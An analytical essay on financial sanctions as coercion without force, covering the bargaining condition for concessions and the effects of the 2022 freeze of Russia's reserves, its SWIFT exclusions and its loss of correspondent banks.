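# Financial sanctions and the limits of coercion without force: Russia, Iran, North Korea and the case of an AI leader

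## What financial sanctions are and when they count as coercion

Financial sanctions are government measures that freeze a target's assets or deny it payments, credit and other financial services. The state or group of states that imposes them is called the sender. Governments use them far more than they did a generation ago. The US Treasury's main sanctions list had fewer than 1,000 entries in 2000 and has nearly 20,000 now, according to a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

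Nobody has tested whether a state that led the world in finance, perhaps because it also led in artificial intelligence, could make an industrial state obey without using force. The closest case is the pressure that the United States and its allies have put on Russia, Iran and North Korea. The United States and its allies have financial dominance, meaning that they control the currencies, banks and payment channels that most other countries use for cross-border business. To judge what this pressure achieved, it helps to know first what the measures do to a target and what the senders wanted from them.

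### The instruments

Under an asset freeze, the target still legally owns its property but cannot use it. The UK Government's *Deter, disrupt and demonstrate* (2024) describes a mostly clerical process in Britain. Officials add a name to a public list and send an alert to thousands of subscribers, including hundreds of banks. The banks then block the target's funds for as long as the name stays on the list, unless the Treasury grants a licence. A freeze on a central bank can cover its foreign reserves, which are the foreign currency, securities and gold it holds to pay for imports and support its own currency.

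Exclusion from SWIFT cuts a bank off from the messaging network that most banks use to send each other cross-border payment instructions. SWIFT does not move money itself, so an excluded bank may still have accounts abroad, but it loses the standard way of sending instructions about them.

Losing correspondent banks does more damage. A correspondent bank holds an account for another bank and makes or receives payments for it in a foreign currency. A bank in Minsk that has no access to one, either directly or through other banks, cannot collect dollars for a local exporter. Correspondents also tend to drop lawful customers in a sanctioned country because they fear later penalties. This practice, which bankers call de-risking, can spread the damage well beyond those on the sanctions list.

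Secondary sanctions are penalties on firms and banks in third countries for doing business with the target. They make those firms and banks choose between business with the target and access to the sender's financial system. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, many of the penalties it restored applied to foreign firms, some with no presence in America. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet."

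### Why only a few states can use them

Any government can freeze the assets a target holds in domestic banks, but the target can usually take its business elsewhere. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) uses the shape of economic networks to explain why some governments can do much more. New members of a network tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections, and a service becomes more useful as more people use it. Over time, a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic, and they are hard to leave because a rival has to persuade many users to move at once.

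SWIFT's history fits this account. In the 1970s the New York bank that later became Citibank was developing a private messaging system. European and American competitors worried about depending on it, so they set up SWIFT as a cooperative. They put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between London and New York. The network grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted cheaper and faster payments, and Farrell and Newman stress that the political uses came later and by accident.

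Dollar banking is similarly lopsided. In the data behind the Becker Friedman Institute brief, 90 percent of the banks in emerging and developing economies that list any correspondents have one for dollars, against 34 percent for Chinese yuan. Chains of dollar or euro correspondents can connect four to five times as many pairs of banks across borders as yuan chains. Ten banks account for 77 percent of the dollar network's centrality, a measure of how likely a random walk from bank to bank is to arrive at a given bank. In the euro and yuan networks, the top ten account for about half.

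Farrell and Newman argue that a state with authority over such hubs can use them in two ways. It can see who pays whom from the hub's records, which they call the panopticon effect. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data by subpoena, and SWIFT found it hard to refuse, partly because it kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. The state can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, American and European measures together compelled SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

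Position alone does not give a state these powers. It also needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub to act. Farrell and Newman doubt that the European Union would have moved against Iran's banks without American pressure, because its decision-making is so fragmented. They also thought Washington might struggle to act alone against a company based in Belgium. The events of 2018 count somewhat against that second judgement, since SWIFT delisted key Iranian institutions under threat of American sanctions while the EU was resisting the step. (SWIFT's stated reason was the stability of the financial system.)

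Farrell and Newman's theory excludes markets for commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. This limit matters a good deal for oil exporters, because a sender may control the payment for a cargo without controlling the cargo. How much of a target's trade it can stop depends on the sender's coverage, which is the share of the target's possible suppliers, buyers or payment routes that the sender controls.

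### Four aims that debates run together

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Such an advantage falls short of a concession, and those who impose sanctions often want something other than a concession.

Coercion means using threatened or actual harm to make a government change a policy it would otherwise have kept. Attrition means reducing what a target can afford or produce, whether or not its government changes policy. Deterrence means threatening harm to prevent a target from taking some action in the first place. Signalling means expressing condemnation or resolve to an audience, and it can succeed without any economic effect.

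The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War shows that a measure can weaken an enemy without coercing it. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, points out that the Allies wanted both to weaken the German army and to make the German people press for surrender. The blockade contributed to Germany's military defeat, so it succeeded as attrition, which Pape calls economic warfare. It failed as coercion because it produced no popular pressure on the government, which surrendered only when it saw that its military position was hopeless. Since the blockade was a naval measure, the example illustrates the difference between the two aims but is not evidence about financial tools.

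*Sanctions Against Russia* (Perrotta Berlin, 2026) notes that the prospect of sanctions failed to deter Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. She estimates that Russia then lost around $100 billion in oil and gas income between 2022 and 2024 but still received several hundred billion dollars a year, so the attrition was only partial. The sanctions also conveyed condemnation, but Russia kept fighting.

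Governments are not always clear about what their sanctions are for. The UK Government says its sanctions are meant to deter, disrupt and demonstrate, and describes those on Russia as designed to deny Putin the means to continue his war. A commentary from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, noted that these three purposes leave out a basic goal, forcing the target to change course. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, but the UK's strategy does list changing the target's behaviour among its aims elsewhere. Even so, a policy designed to deny the target means can go on for years without offering anyone in the target's government terms they could accept.

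Scholars disagree about how much any of this should count. The political scientist Baldwin observed that policymakers use sanctions more and more while academics keep denying their usefulness. He also explored whether scholars who argue over sanctions are talking about different things. He would credit a sender with at least partial success whenever it makes the target worse off for refusing. Pape replies that no sanction could fail by this standard. Baldwin has a point about policy, since making an enemy poorer may be worthwhile even if it doesn't comply. But whether money can replace force in making a state obey is a question about coercion, and Pape's stricter test is the right one for answering it.

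### The bargaining condition

Whether coercion works depends on what the target's rulers expect from each of their choices. A first model needs only three quantities: L, the loss that sanctions relief would end; V, the value to the rulers of what the sender demands; and p, the rulers' estimate of the chance that relief comes and lasts.

If they defy the sender, they keep V and bear L. If they concede, they give up V, and with probability 1 − p they bear L anyway. Conceding is therefore the cheaper course when V + (1 − p) × L is less than L, which simplifies to:

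p × L > V

Suppose a government expects sanctions to cost it $100 billion over the years its leaders care about, and values its weapons programme at $40 billion. If the leaders see an 80 percent chance that conceding will bring lasting relief, conceding is worth $80 billion to them and they should take the deal. At 30 percent, it is worth $30 billion, so they should keep the programme even though the sanctions cost two and a half times its value. The break-even chance is the programme's value divided by the cost of the sanctions (V/L), which here is 40 percent.

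If the sender doubles the pressure, L rises to $200 billion and the break-even chance falls to 20 percent. But suppose this required a new law that the sender's president cannot waive, and the target's leaders now put the chance of relief at 15 percent. The expected relief from conceding is again $30 billion, so they still refuse.

L is smaller than the total damage because it excludes losses that lifting the sanctions would not reverse, such as customers who have permanently switched to other suppliers. It is also the loss as the rulers feel it, and Pape argues that even unpopular elites can often shift the burden onto opponents or groups without political rights. V can be much larger than the demand alone would suggest, because nationalism makes it harder to give in to foreigners and a government may fear that one concession will invite the next demand. If the demand is that the rulers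 give up power, V may exceed any L that sanctions can produce.

The condition also assumes that sanctions stay in place if the target refuses. If its rulers see some chance, q, that the sender will tire of the sanctions and lift them anyway, they should compare (p − q) × L with V. That chance gives the target a reason to wait, even when the sender's promises are credible.

A threat includes an assurance that the harm will stop if the target complies. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that most arguments about sanctions neglect this assurance because they concentrate on increasing L until the target gives way. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the embargo on Iraq. He told his advisers that the country could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." Because he believed p was near zero, the size of L gave him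 little reason to comply.

p can fall in several ways. Senders attach many demands to one punishment, so yielding on a single issue brings no relief. The UK government has given itself the legal power to keep its Russia sanctions until Moscow pays compensation to Ukraine, so ending the war might not be enough. Several governments, or several branches of one, may each be able to keep the penalty in place. In 2017, for example, the US Congress restricted the president's freedom to lift some Russia sanctions. Later events can also lead a sender to withdraw relief it has agreed to give. In 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue held in South Korea in return for five detainees. Iran freed them, and the money moved to Qatar. After Hamas attacked Israel, Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again before Iran had used any of them, as Pauly recounts.

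A state's dominance may be part of the reason its coercion fails. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so, because a strong state can easily make further demands. They tested this in 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imagined crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers randomly varied which side was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam. Respondents found China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible when China was stronger, and they found its assurances more credible when it had kept the bargain. Because the study tested the public's reactions to a military scenario, it provides little evidence of how large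 the effect would be on a finance ministry under sanctions. It is still a reason to doubt that more financial power always produces more obedience.

Coercion can sometimes work even when the assurance is weak. In Pauly's own account, Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 under severe military threat, although no one tried to reassure it. But the concession was partial, and parts of the programme continued in secret. In the condition, a very large L can make up for a low p when the rulers can limit the concession to something of modest V.

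### What would count as evidence

Nobody can observe p or V directly, so the case for coercion has to rest on recorded evidence. We first need evidence of the sender's demand, because without it we can't distinguish a concession from a change of plan. Pape requires that the target concede a significant part of the demand, that the sender threatened or imposed sanctions before the target changed its behavior, and that no more credible explanation for the change exists.

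The economic cost of sanctions is hard to establish. Before-and-after comparisons can be badly misleading, because an economy can grow while losing a lot to sanctions, or shrink mainly for another reason, such as a fall in the oil price. Russia's official growth figures, for instance, largely reflect military spending. Perrotta Berlin argues for comparing the economy with how it would have performed without sanctions, but nobody can observe that.

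Any judgment about whether sanctions worked must also account for other pressures on the target at the time, above all military ones. Pape goes by timing. If a government holds out for years under sanctions and gives way shortly after a military threat, he credits the threat, unless credible statements by its leaders at the time attribute the decision to sanctions. If both pressures arrive within days of each other and no credible statements from the leaders survive, he calls the case indeterminate. His example is white-ruled Rhodesia, where sanctions began in 1965 and had little effect on the economy for ten years. The government sought terms only after guerrillas with bases in Mozambique and more foreign arms had worn it down.

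The rule probably gives force too much credit. Years of lost income can leave a government less able to resist the threat of force that finally makes it concede, and Pape does not address whether economic pressure makes force more effective. But a concession that took both sanctions and force is weak evidence of what sanctions could have achieved alone.

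## Russia, 2022: freezing the central bank's reserves

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and the European Union banned transactions with Russia's central bank and froze about $300 billion in reserves that it held under their jurisdiction. The freeze came before most trade restrictions took effect, so its first effects are easier to isolate than those of later sanctions, although the war was also frightening savers and investors. The ruble collapsed, and Russians rushed to withdraw their money from banks. The panic ended within a few weeks, and by June the ruble was stronger than before the invasion.

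### What the central bank lost

A central bank builds up reserves in good years to sell in bad ones. If people rush to swap rubles for dollars, the bank can sell them dollars from its reserves, which keeps the price of a dollar from jumping. It can also supply dollars to importers and indebted banks when nobody abroad will lend to them.

Apart from gold in its own vaults, a central bank's reserves are claims on institutions abroad. A euro deposit may be an entry in the books of a bank in Frankfurt, and a French government bond is an entry at a securities depository. The central bank spends either one by sending an instruction to the institution that holds it, and a freeze is an order to that institution not to carry out the instruction.

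Russia held $643.2 billion in reserves on 18 February 2022, according to Hilgenstock's *How Russia Avoided a Financial Crisis and What to Do Next*. After the first sanctions over Crimea in 2014, the central bank had shifted towards gold and Chinese yuan to guard against further sanctions. Russian holdings of US Treasury bonds fell from $96 billion to $15 billion in April and May 2018 alone. Even so, almost half of the reserves, up to $315 billion, were still in countries that later joined the sanctions because, Hilgenstock explains, nobody can move that much money quickly.

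The rest of the reserves shrank by another $72 billion during 2022, though $40 billion of that was only because a strong dollar reduced the dollar value of holdings in other currencies. That left about $250 billion, which the central bank could use only by dealing outside the main financial centres.

Most of the frozen money is at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds and settles securities for banks and governments. At the end of June 2026, it had €202 billion of sanctioned Russian assets on a balance sheet of €241 billion, according to its *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026).

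### The first three months

The central bank sold $1 billion on Thursday, the day of the invasion, a smaller amount on Friday, and nothing on Monday. Nabiullina's *Statement by Bank of Russia Governor Elvira Nabiullina* (2022) attributes the halt to the restrictions on the bank's dollar and euro reserves. The ruble fell that Monday to as low as 119.50 per dollar, 30 percent below Friday's close, according to AKIpress' *Russian central bank hikes key rate to 20%* (2022). A dollar had cost about 75 rubles before the war, so the ruble had lost 37 percent of its value.

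Meanwhile depositors were taking cash out of the banks, including Sberbank, the largest. Within days the banking system went from a surplus of 200 to 300 billion rubles to a shortage of 7 trillion. This shortage was the easier half of the problem, because the freeze didn't stop the Bank of Russia from creating rubles. It lent the banks whatever they needed, up to 10 trillion rubles at the peak. But people holding rubles they didn't trust would want dollars, which the central bank could not create and could now barely sell.

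Russia's central bank responded by making rubles more rewarding to hold and dollars harder to get. It raised its policy rate from 9.5 to 20 percent, and commercial banks then raised the interest they paid savers. BOFIT's *CBR keeps its key rate at a record high 20 % level* (2022), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's research institute, credits the higher deposit rates with reducing the hoarding of cash. The authorities also stopped foreigners from selling Russian securities, capped cash withdrawals from foreign-currency accounts at $10,000 and for a time charged a fee on purchases of foreign currency.

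The government also ordered exporters to sell 80 percent of their foreign earnings for rubles. In effect, oil and metals companies took over the central bank's job of supplying dollars. On 18 March Nabiullina described the capital controls as "a forced decision", because the bank could make only limited use of its reserves.

By that date the banks' shortfall had more than halved and savers were moving money back into time deposits. The banks had returned to their pre-war position by the end of March. Inflation peaked at 17.8 percent in April. In late May, as fears of a weak ruble faded, the government lowered the required sale of exporters' earnings to 50 percent, and the central bank later cut its policy rate below the pre-war level.

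### Why the shock passed

*Sanctions and the Exchange Rate* (Itskhoki and Mukhin, 2025) explains the ruble's path by who supplies dollars to Russia's currency market and who buys them. Exporters and the central bank supply dollars, while importers and savers who want to hold dollars buy them. At the end of February the central bank had to stop selling dollars just as savers rushed to buy them, and the ruble plunged. By April exporters were earning far more than usual while importers were buying far less, so dollars had become plentiful.

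Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly trade can make up for a freeze. If we leave aside smaller items such as interest payments, a country's foreign assets change each month by

change in foreign assets = export income − spending on imports

Itskhoki and Mukhin give the following monthly figures for Russia, in billions of dollars:

| | Before the war | Spring 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Export income | 35 | 50 |
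| Spending on imports | 30 | 17 |
| Surplus | 5 | 33 |

At $33 billion a month, Russia would earn the equivalent of the frozen $300 billion in about nine months, compared with five years at the pre-war rate. The spring pace did not last, because imports had recovered to $24 billion a month by midsummer and energy prices later fell. Hilgenstock still put the surplus for 2022 at more than $200 billion. Chatham House's *The 'Fortress Russia' economy has adapted well to pressure* (2025) cites IMF data showing a total surplus of about $375 billion since the invasion, more than the amount frozen.

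The new money was an imperfect substitute for the frozen reserves. Companies and banks held part of it, so Nabiullina could not simply sell it in the next panic. The surplus was also partly a sign of damage. Of the $28 billion by which it grew each month, $13 billion came from goods that Russia no longer bought, including parts its factories needed.

The other $15 billion came from higher export income. The senders had chosen to leave most energy trade and the payments for it open, and the invasion had pushed up prices. If buyers had instead cut Russia's export income in half, to $17.5 billion a month, Russia would have had almost no surplus even with imports down to $17 billion. Nearly every dollar that frightened savers wanted would then have had to come from its remaining reserves. Itskhoki and Mukhin speculate that sanctions aimed at imports while export income boomed allowed Russia to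 avoid a full currency and banking crisis. They leave open whether sanctions aimed at exports would have made one unavoidable. Such sanctions would also have cost the senders more, because taking Russian energy off the market raises the price everyone else pays.

The freeze itself explains little of the ruble's fall. A country that loses access to $300 billion loses roughly the interest on it each year. At 4 percent, that is $12 billion, compared with Russia's prewar exports of about $420 billion a year. In Itskhoki and Mukhin's model, the freeze weakens the ruble by only 3 percent. Most of the fall came from the rush into foreign currency. Russian households alone added about $20 billion in foreign cash.

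The freeze did more harm by taking away the reserves the central bank needed to meet that rush. In the model, a bank with enough usable reserves can sell savers all the dollars they want, and neither the exchange rate nor imports need to change. Itskhoki and Mukhin think this indirect effect was probably much larger than the direct one, but they do not quantify it. So the freeze was dangerous while the panic lasted, and after that it was mainly a loss of wealth.

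Good evidence supports this account. Itskhoki and Mukhin first set up their model in 2022 from early estimates of trade and capital flows, without fitting it to the exchange rate. It predicted that the ruble would return to its pre-war level around February 2023, which is roughly what happened. But that version combined the panic and the government's controls in a single number, so we can't infer from its success how much of the recovery the controls produced. Hilgenstock attributes more of the recovery to the central bank's measures and to the small volume of trading that remained.

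### Why the exchange rate is a poor measure of harm

*A Minimalist Model for the Ruble During the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (Lorenzoni and Werning, 2022) shows why the ruble is a poor measure of whether the sanctions worked. Many commentators relied on it and took its recovery as proof that the sanctions had failed.

Imagine that Russia earns $100 from exports and spends $60 on Western goods and $40 on goods from elsewhere. Then the West stops selling. Russia still earns $100, but it can now spend the money only on goods from elsewhere or save it for later. Russians were glad to have the first $40 worth of those other goods, but they want the next $60 worth a good deal less. At the old exchange rate they would rather buy more haircuts and restaurant meals at home, and the supply of those has not grown. Foreign goods therefore have to become cheaper relative to domestic ones. In Lorenzoni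 and Werning's notation, slightly simplified, the market settles where

u′(cO) / u′(cN) = S × pO / pN

Here cO is the amount Russians buy of goods from elsewhere, and cN is the amount they buy of domestic goods and services. Each u′ is the value to them of one more unit, pO is the price of goods from elsewhere in dollars, pN is the price of domestic goods and services in rubles, and S is the number of rubles per dollar. When cO rises, one more unit of those goods is worth less, so the left side falls. With both prices fixed, S has to fall too, so the ruble strengthens. Russians are nevertheless worse off, because they have lost the goods they preferred. If Chinese cars were perfect substitutes for German ones, the ban would neither move the ruble nor do any harm, so in this example a stronger ruble is a sign that the sanctions are working.

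Itskhoki and Mukhin extend the argument to sanctions on exports. In the simplest version of their model, a lasting sanction that worsens Russia's terms of trade by 10 percent cuts its imports by 10 percent, whether it targets imports or exports. The ruble strengthens by 3.3 percent if the sanction raises import prices, but weakens by 6.7 percent if it lowers export prices and foreign assets by the same percentage. These figures assume an elasticity of 1.5, which measures how readily Russians switch between foreign and domestic goods. The harm to consumers is the same in both cases. Higher oil prices also strengthen the ruble, but they make Russia richer. In the summer of 2022, import restrictions and high energy prices were both pushing the ruble up, and it was impossible to tell from the exchange rate alone how much each contributed.

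The pattern does not seem unique to Russia. *Sanctions and the Exchange Rate in Time*, a study of weekly exchange rates in many earlier sanctions episodes, found that import restrictions, trade embargoes and asset freezes tended to move currencies in the directions the theory predicts.

Consumption is a better measure of the harm. Itskhoki and Mukhin estimate that between the invasion and September 2024, import restrictions lowered Russian consumption by 7 percent, export restrictions by 1.8 percent, and the freeze and changes in the remaining reserves together by 0.6 percent. These are rough figures from a model that leaves out changes in domestic production. But the differences are large, and the freeze, which caused the most alarm in February 2022, had the smallest estimated effect. A 0.6 percent loss of consumption gives a government little reason to abandon a war it has just started.

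### The frozen money since 2022

As the bonds Russia held matured, Euroclear could not pay the proceeds to Moscow, so cash built up on its balance sheet. Euroclear invests this cash and earned €6.9 billion in interest on the Russian assets in 2024, €5 billion in 2025 and €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Euroclear earned €3.6 billion in interest in 2026* (Mamaev, 2026), a Russian state media report that draws on Euroclear's accounts. This income has declined with interest rates. The total held keeps growing because part of the income goes back into the blocked account (Belga News Agency, *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark*, 2026).

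The EU takes most of the profit for Ukraine. It argues that the earnings belong to Euroclear, not Russia, so taking them is not confiscation. Euroclear made the first payment, €1.55 billion, in July 2024 (Euroclear 2024), and the total had reached about €8 billion by the autumn of 2026. In 2024 the G7 governments also agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, to be repaid from these earnings. The arrangement commits them to a long freeze. Euroclear set aside €1.5 billion for the EU in the first half of 2026, and at that rate repaying $50 billion would take about 14 years, even without interest.

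Using the principal has proved much harder. In 2025 the European Commission proposed lending Euroclear's Russian cash to Ukraine, which would repay the loan only if Russia paid compensation for the war. In December the EU's governments made the freeze open-ended, so that no single member could end it by refusing to renew it. But they could not agree on the loan and decided to borrow against the EU's budget instead. Euronews' *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions about Russian assets* (2026) describes this as a failed attempt.

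Belgium was the main obstacle. Euroclear holds the invested cash but owes a matching debt to Russia's central bank, and it would still owe that debt if the cash went to Ukraine. Euroclear has about €9.2 billion of core capital, and a court could order it to repay Russia more than twenty times that amount. Belgium fears that its taxpayers would have to cover the rest. Belgian officials therefore want a "complete and legally watertight solution" that covers the liabilities of Euroclear and the Belgian state as well as the assets, according to The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026).

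Russia's central bank won a case against Euroclear in Moscow in May 2026, and in July the court rejected Euroclear's appeal. Russian courts can do little inside the EU, because EU law does not recognise such judgments. The rating agency Fitch called the legal and liquidity risks to Euroclear remote over the following 12 to 18 months.

The debate reopened in August 2026, when Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked the EU to find ways to use the assets. Ukraine's defence costs were rising and governments were negotiating the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, a former German defence minister, and Nathalie Loiseau, a French member of the European Parliament, proposed a separate EU custodian to take over the assets from Euroclear. The assets could then back a new loan to Ukraine. The transfer would meet Belgium's objection only if the debt to Russia moved with the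 cash. In late November the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* quoted an unnamed European source who said that the assets might go to an international body to get round Belgium (Fenin and Sechkin, 2026, *Frozen Russian assets may move from Euroclear to an international organisation*). One anonymous source is weak evidence of what the EU will do.

Opponents also worry that other countries will stop trusting Europe with their money. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, has warned that investors doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law, according to Sputnik's *Investors Doubt EU's Commitment to Rule of Law Over Frozen Russian Assets* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an obvious interest in that message, and Urbain has an interest in protecting her company. *Dynamics of the Currency Composition of Central Bank Reserves* (2026) offers some independent support. It found that EU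 sanctions are associated with a lower share of euros and a higher share of yuan in central banks' reserves, though this is a correlation and concerns sanctions in general. Clients have not obviously lost confidence in Euroclear, where they kept over €45 trillion of assets in mid-2026, after more than four years of the freeze. Nobody knows how they would react if the EU spent the principal.

### Whether the assets are leverage

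Some who want to leave the principal alone see it as a bargaining chip in peace talks. Russia wants the money back, so an offer to return it might win a concession. In the bargaining condition, the frozen assets are part of L, the loss that sanctions relief would end. If the EU gives the money to Ukraine, that part drops out of L, because Europe can no longer offer to return it.

Chatham House makes the opposite case, that seizing the assets and spending them on Ukraine's defence would put more pressure on Moscow to consider peace. This could well be true, but it would work differently, as war finance. The money would buy weapons and keep Ukraine solvent, making it harder for Russia to get what it wants by fighting, so the pressure would depend on Ukraine's army.

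Europe would lose little bargaining power by spending Russia's frozen reserves if Moscow already believes it will never recover them, and Moscow has good reason to believe that. The G7 governments have said that the assets will stay frozen until Russia pays for the damage it has done to Ukraine, and in February 2025 the World Bank and its partners estimated the cost of rebuilding at $524 billion. On those terms, Russia would have to accept a bill of $524 billion to regain the use of about $300 billion. If relief means getting the money back, the rulers' estimate of p, the chance that conceding brings lasting relief, must be close to zero. The G7 loans reduce p further, because they are supposed to be repaid from income on the assets, and returning the assets would end that income.

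The EU could also spend the money gradually. If it used €40 billion a year and promised to stop once Russia accepted a ceasefire, each year of war would cost Russia another €40 billion that it might otherwise recover. But the threat works only if Russia expects to get the remainder back, so the sanctioning countries would have to drop or reduce their demand for compensation.

There is some reason to think that terms could change. An American draft peace plan made public in November 2025 would have put $100 billion of the assets into rebuilding Ukraine under American leadership and much of the rest into joint investments with Russia. The offer could not have included the principal if Europe had already spent it. Russia's lawsuits suggest that it has not given up on the money, though suing is much easier than ending a war, and the suits may be meant mainly to frighten Belgium. Russia did not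 stop fighting in return for the American offer, but the plan also dealt with territory, Ukraine's army and NATO, so its failure is weak evidence of what the money alone could have achieved.

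## Russia: cutting banks off from SWIFT and the dollar

The trade surplus that rescued the ruble in 2022 depended on foreign buyers being able to pay Russian exporters. The senders sanctioned Russia's banks to make these payments harder, along with Russian payments for imports. Less than three weeks after the invasion, the EU disconnected seven banks from SWIFT, including VTB, the second largest. In June 2022 it disconnected three more, including Sberbank, the largest, which it had spared at first out of concern for energy payments. Iran's banks had lost access to SWIFT in 2012, but the measure had never been used against an economy as large as Russia's.

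By the end of 2023, the United States had also frozen the assets of more than 50 of Russia's largest banks and barred Americans from dealing with them, according to *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise.

### One payment, before and after sanctions

The Becker Friedman Institute brief uses the example of a fertilizer producer in Belarus that sells to a customer in Azerbaijan for dollars. The mechanics would be the same for a Russian exporter. The Azerbaijani customer's bank has a dollar account at JPMorgan Chase, and the producer's bank has one at Citibank. The money moves in three hops:

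1. JPMorgan takes the dollars out of the Azerbaijani bank's account.
2. JPMorgan pays Citibank through the accounts that both hold at the US Federal Reserve.
3. Citibank adds the dollars to the Belarusian bank's account, and that bank pays the producer.

The second hop makes the system safe. A transfer at the Federal Reserve is final, and the Federal Reserve cannot run out of dollars.

If the United States sanctions the Belarusian bank and Citibank closes its account, the payment has to go through banks outside the United States, which may refuse it. It might take four hops, from the Azerbaijani bank to bank A, then to banks B and C, and then to the Belarusian bank.

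Each bank in the middle charges for its work and runs its own checks, so the payment costs more and takes longer. The banks also have to deposit money with one another in advance, and they can't use that money elsewhere. Without the Federal Reserve to settle between them, bank B might fail while it still owes the money to bank C.

A bank can also simply refuse. If JPMorgan and Citibank each let through 99 percent of such payments, 98 percent arrive. If A, B and C each let through 80 percent, only 51 percent do. (These rates are invented, but they show how quickly refusals add up along a chain.)

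The producer could ask for payment in yuan or rubles instead, or move to a local bank that isn't under sanctions. Switching banks works only if foreign banks are still willing to deal with the new one.

### Why accounts matter more than messages

If the Belarusian bank lost SWIFT but kept its account at Citibank, the two could still exchange instructions through another system or by secure fax, though slowly. Without the account, Citibank would have nowhere to put the dollars, even if the instructions arrived. *Russia's ban from SWIFT*, a commentary from early in the war, therefore reserves the term "nuclear option" for a ban on Western correspondent banks doing business with Russian banks, especially one with no exceptions for food, gas or oil. Le Maire, the French finance minister, used a similar term, "financial nuclear weapon", for exclusion from SWIFT itself.

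The most detailed payment data seem at first to contradict this. Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024), in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, used confidential records from TARGET2, the system through which European banks settled euro payments with each other until March 2023. They tracked the money entering and leaving Russian banks' accounts each day and compared sanctioned banks with unsanctioned ones. In simplified form, their model is

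payments = exp(β × sanctioned + bank effect + day effect)

The variable "sanctioned" is 1 once a bank is under EU sanctions and 0 before. The bank effect controls for lasting differences between banks, such as size, and the day effect controls for shocks that hit all Russian banks at once, such as the invasion. Sanctions multiply a bank's payments by exp(β). For 2022, β was about −2.5, so sanctions cut payments by 92 percent. The milder sanctions of 2014 had cut them by 50 to 59 percent. When Drott and colleagues estimated each type of sanction separately, SWIFT exclusion had the largest effect, cutting payments by 99.9 percent.

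Losing access to SWIFT messages probably explains only a small part of that. Payments fell by about 99 percent between the announcement and the day the exclusion took effect, while the banks could still use SWIFT. European banks had evidently stopped dealing with them. Nine of the ten excluded banks also came under an EU asset freeze, three of them before the exclusion and the rest within about six months after it. The model leaves out American sanctions, which already applied to Russia's two largest banks.

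Customs records also suggest that losing a well-connected bank hurts trade more than losing SWIFT. In *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, Jiao and Wei matched each Russian firm to its main bank for foreign trade in 2017. They then compared how customers of different banks traded the same product with the same country. The table shows the estimated change in imports by customers of each affected group of banks, relative to customers of other banks.

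| | Imports from the West | Imports from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Banks excluded from SWIFT in March 2022 | −24% | −8% |
| Banks excluded from SWIFT in June 2022 | −37% | +6% |
| Western banks operating in Russia | −49% | −27% |

Under pressure from investors and the public, Citibank, Deutsche Bank and others announced their withdrawal from Russia. Western governments had generally not ordered their banks to leave. Western banks had been important to Russian trade because they handled 39 percent of the country's imports by value in 2016, and most firms used only one bank for their trade with a given country.

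These figures are gaps between groups of firms, so they don't mean that Russia's total imports fell by close to 49 percent. Some of the lost business went to customers of other banks. If Western banks' customers included many Western subsidiaries that were leaving Russia anyway, the estimate for those banks is also too high.

### What the sanctioned banks lost

TARGET2 covers only payments in euros. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026), the study behind the Becker Friedman Institute brief, examines the payment routes available in all the main currencies. It combines data on banks' correspondents in each currency and country with American, EU and British sanctions lists from 2021 to 2025. Most of the newly sanctioned banks were Russian, but others were in Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and elsewhere. Some banks in these countries were not sanctioned,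 so Matvos and Neiman could compare sanctioned and unsanctioned banks in the same country.

They found large losses among banks that listed at least one correspondent:

| Share of banks with a correspondent in | Before sanctions | After sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 87% | 28% |
| Euros | 85% | 22% |
| Pounds | 53% | 9% |

Banks under American sanctions lost dollar correspondents in Europe and Asia as well as in the United States. They also lost some correspondents for yuan and, to a lesser degree, rubles, although neither China nor Russia had sanctioned them.

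The dollar access that remained was worse. Before sanctions, a typical bank's dollar correspondents accounted for about 12 percent of the dollar network's centrality, a measure of how well connected banks are. Afterwards, that share fell to about 3 percent, mainly because the large American banks had left. For sanctioned banks that still had dollar access, the route to banks in their country's five main trading partners typically grew by about a third, as from three hops to four in the fertilizer example.

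The true losses could be larger or smaller than the table suggests. Banks that lost every correspondent drop out of the percentages, which makes the decline look smaller. Sanctioned banks also have good reason not to advertise the correspondents they have kept, which could make it look larger. The data show only whether a correspondent relationship exists, not how much money moves through it.

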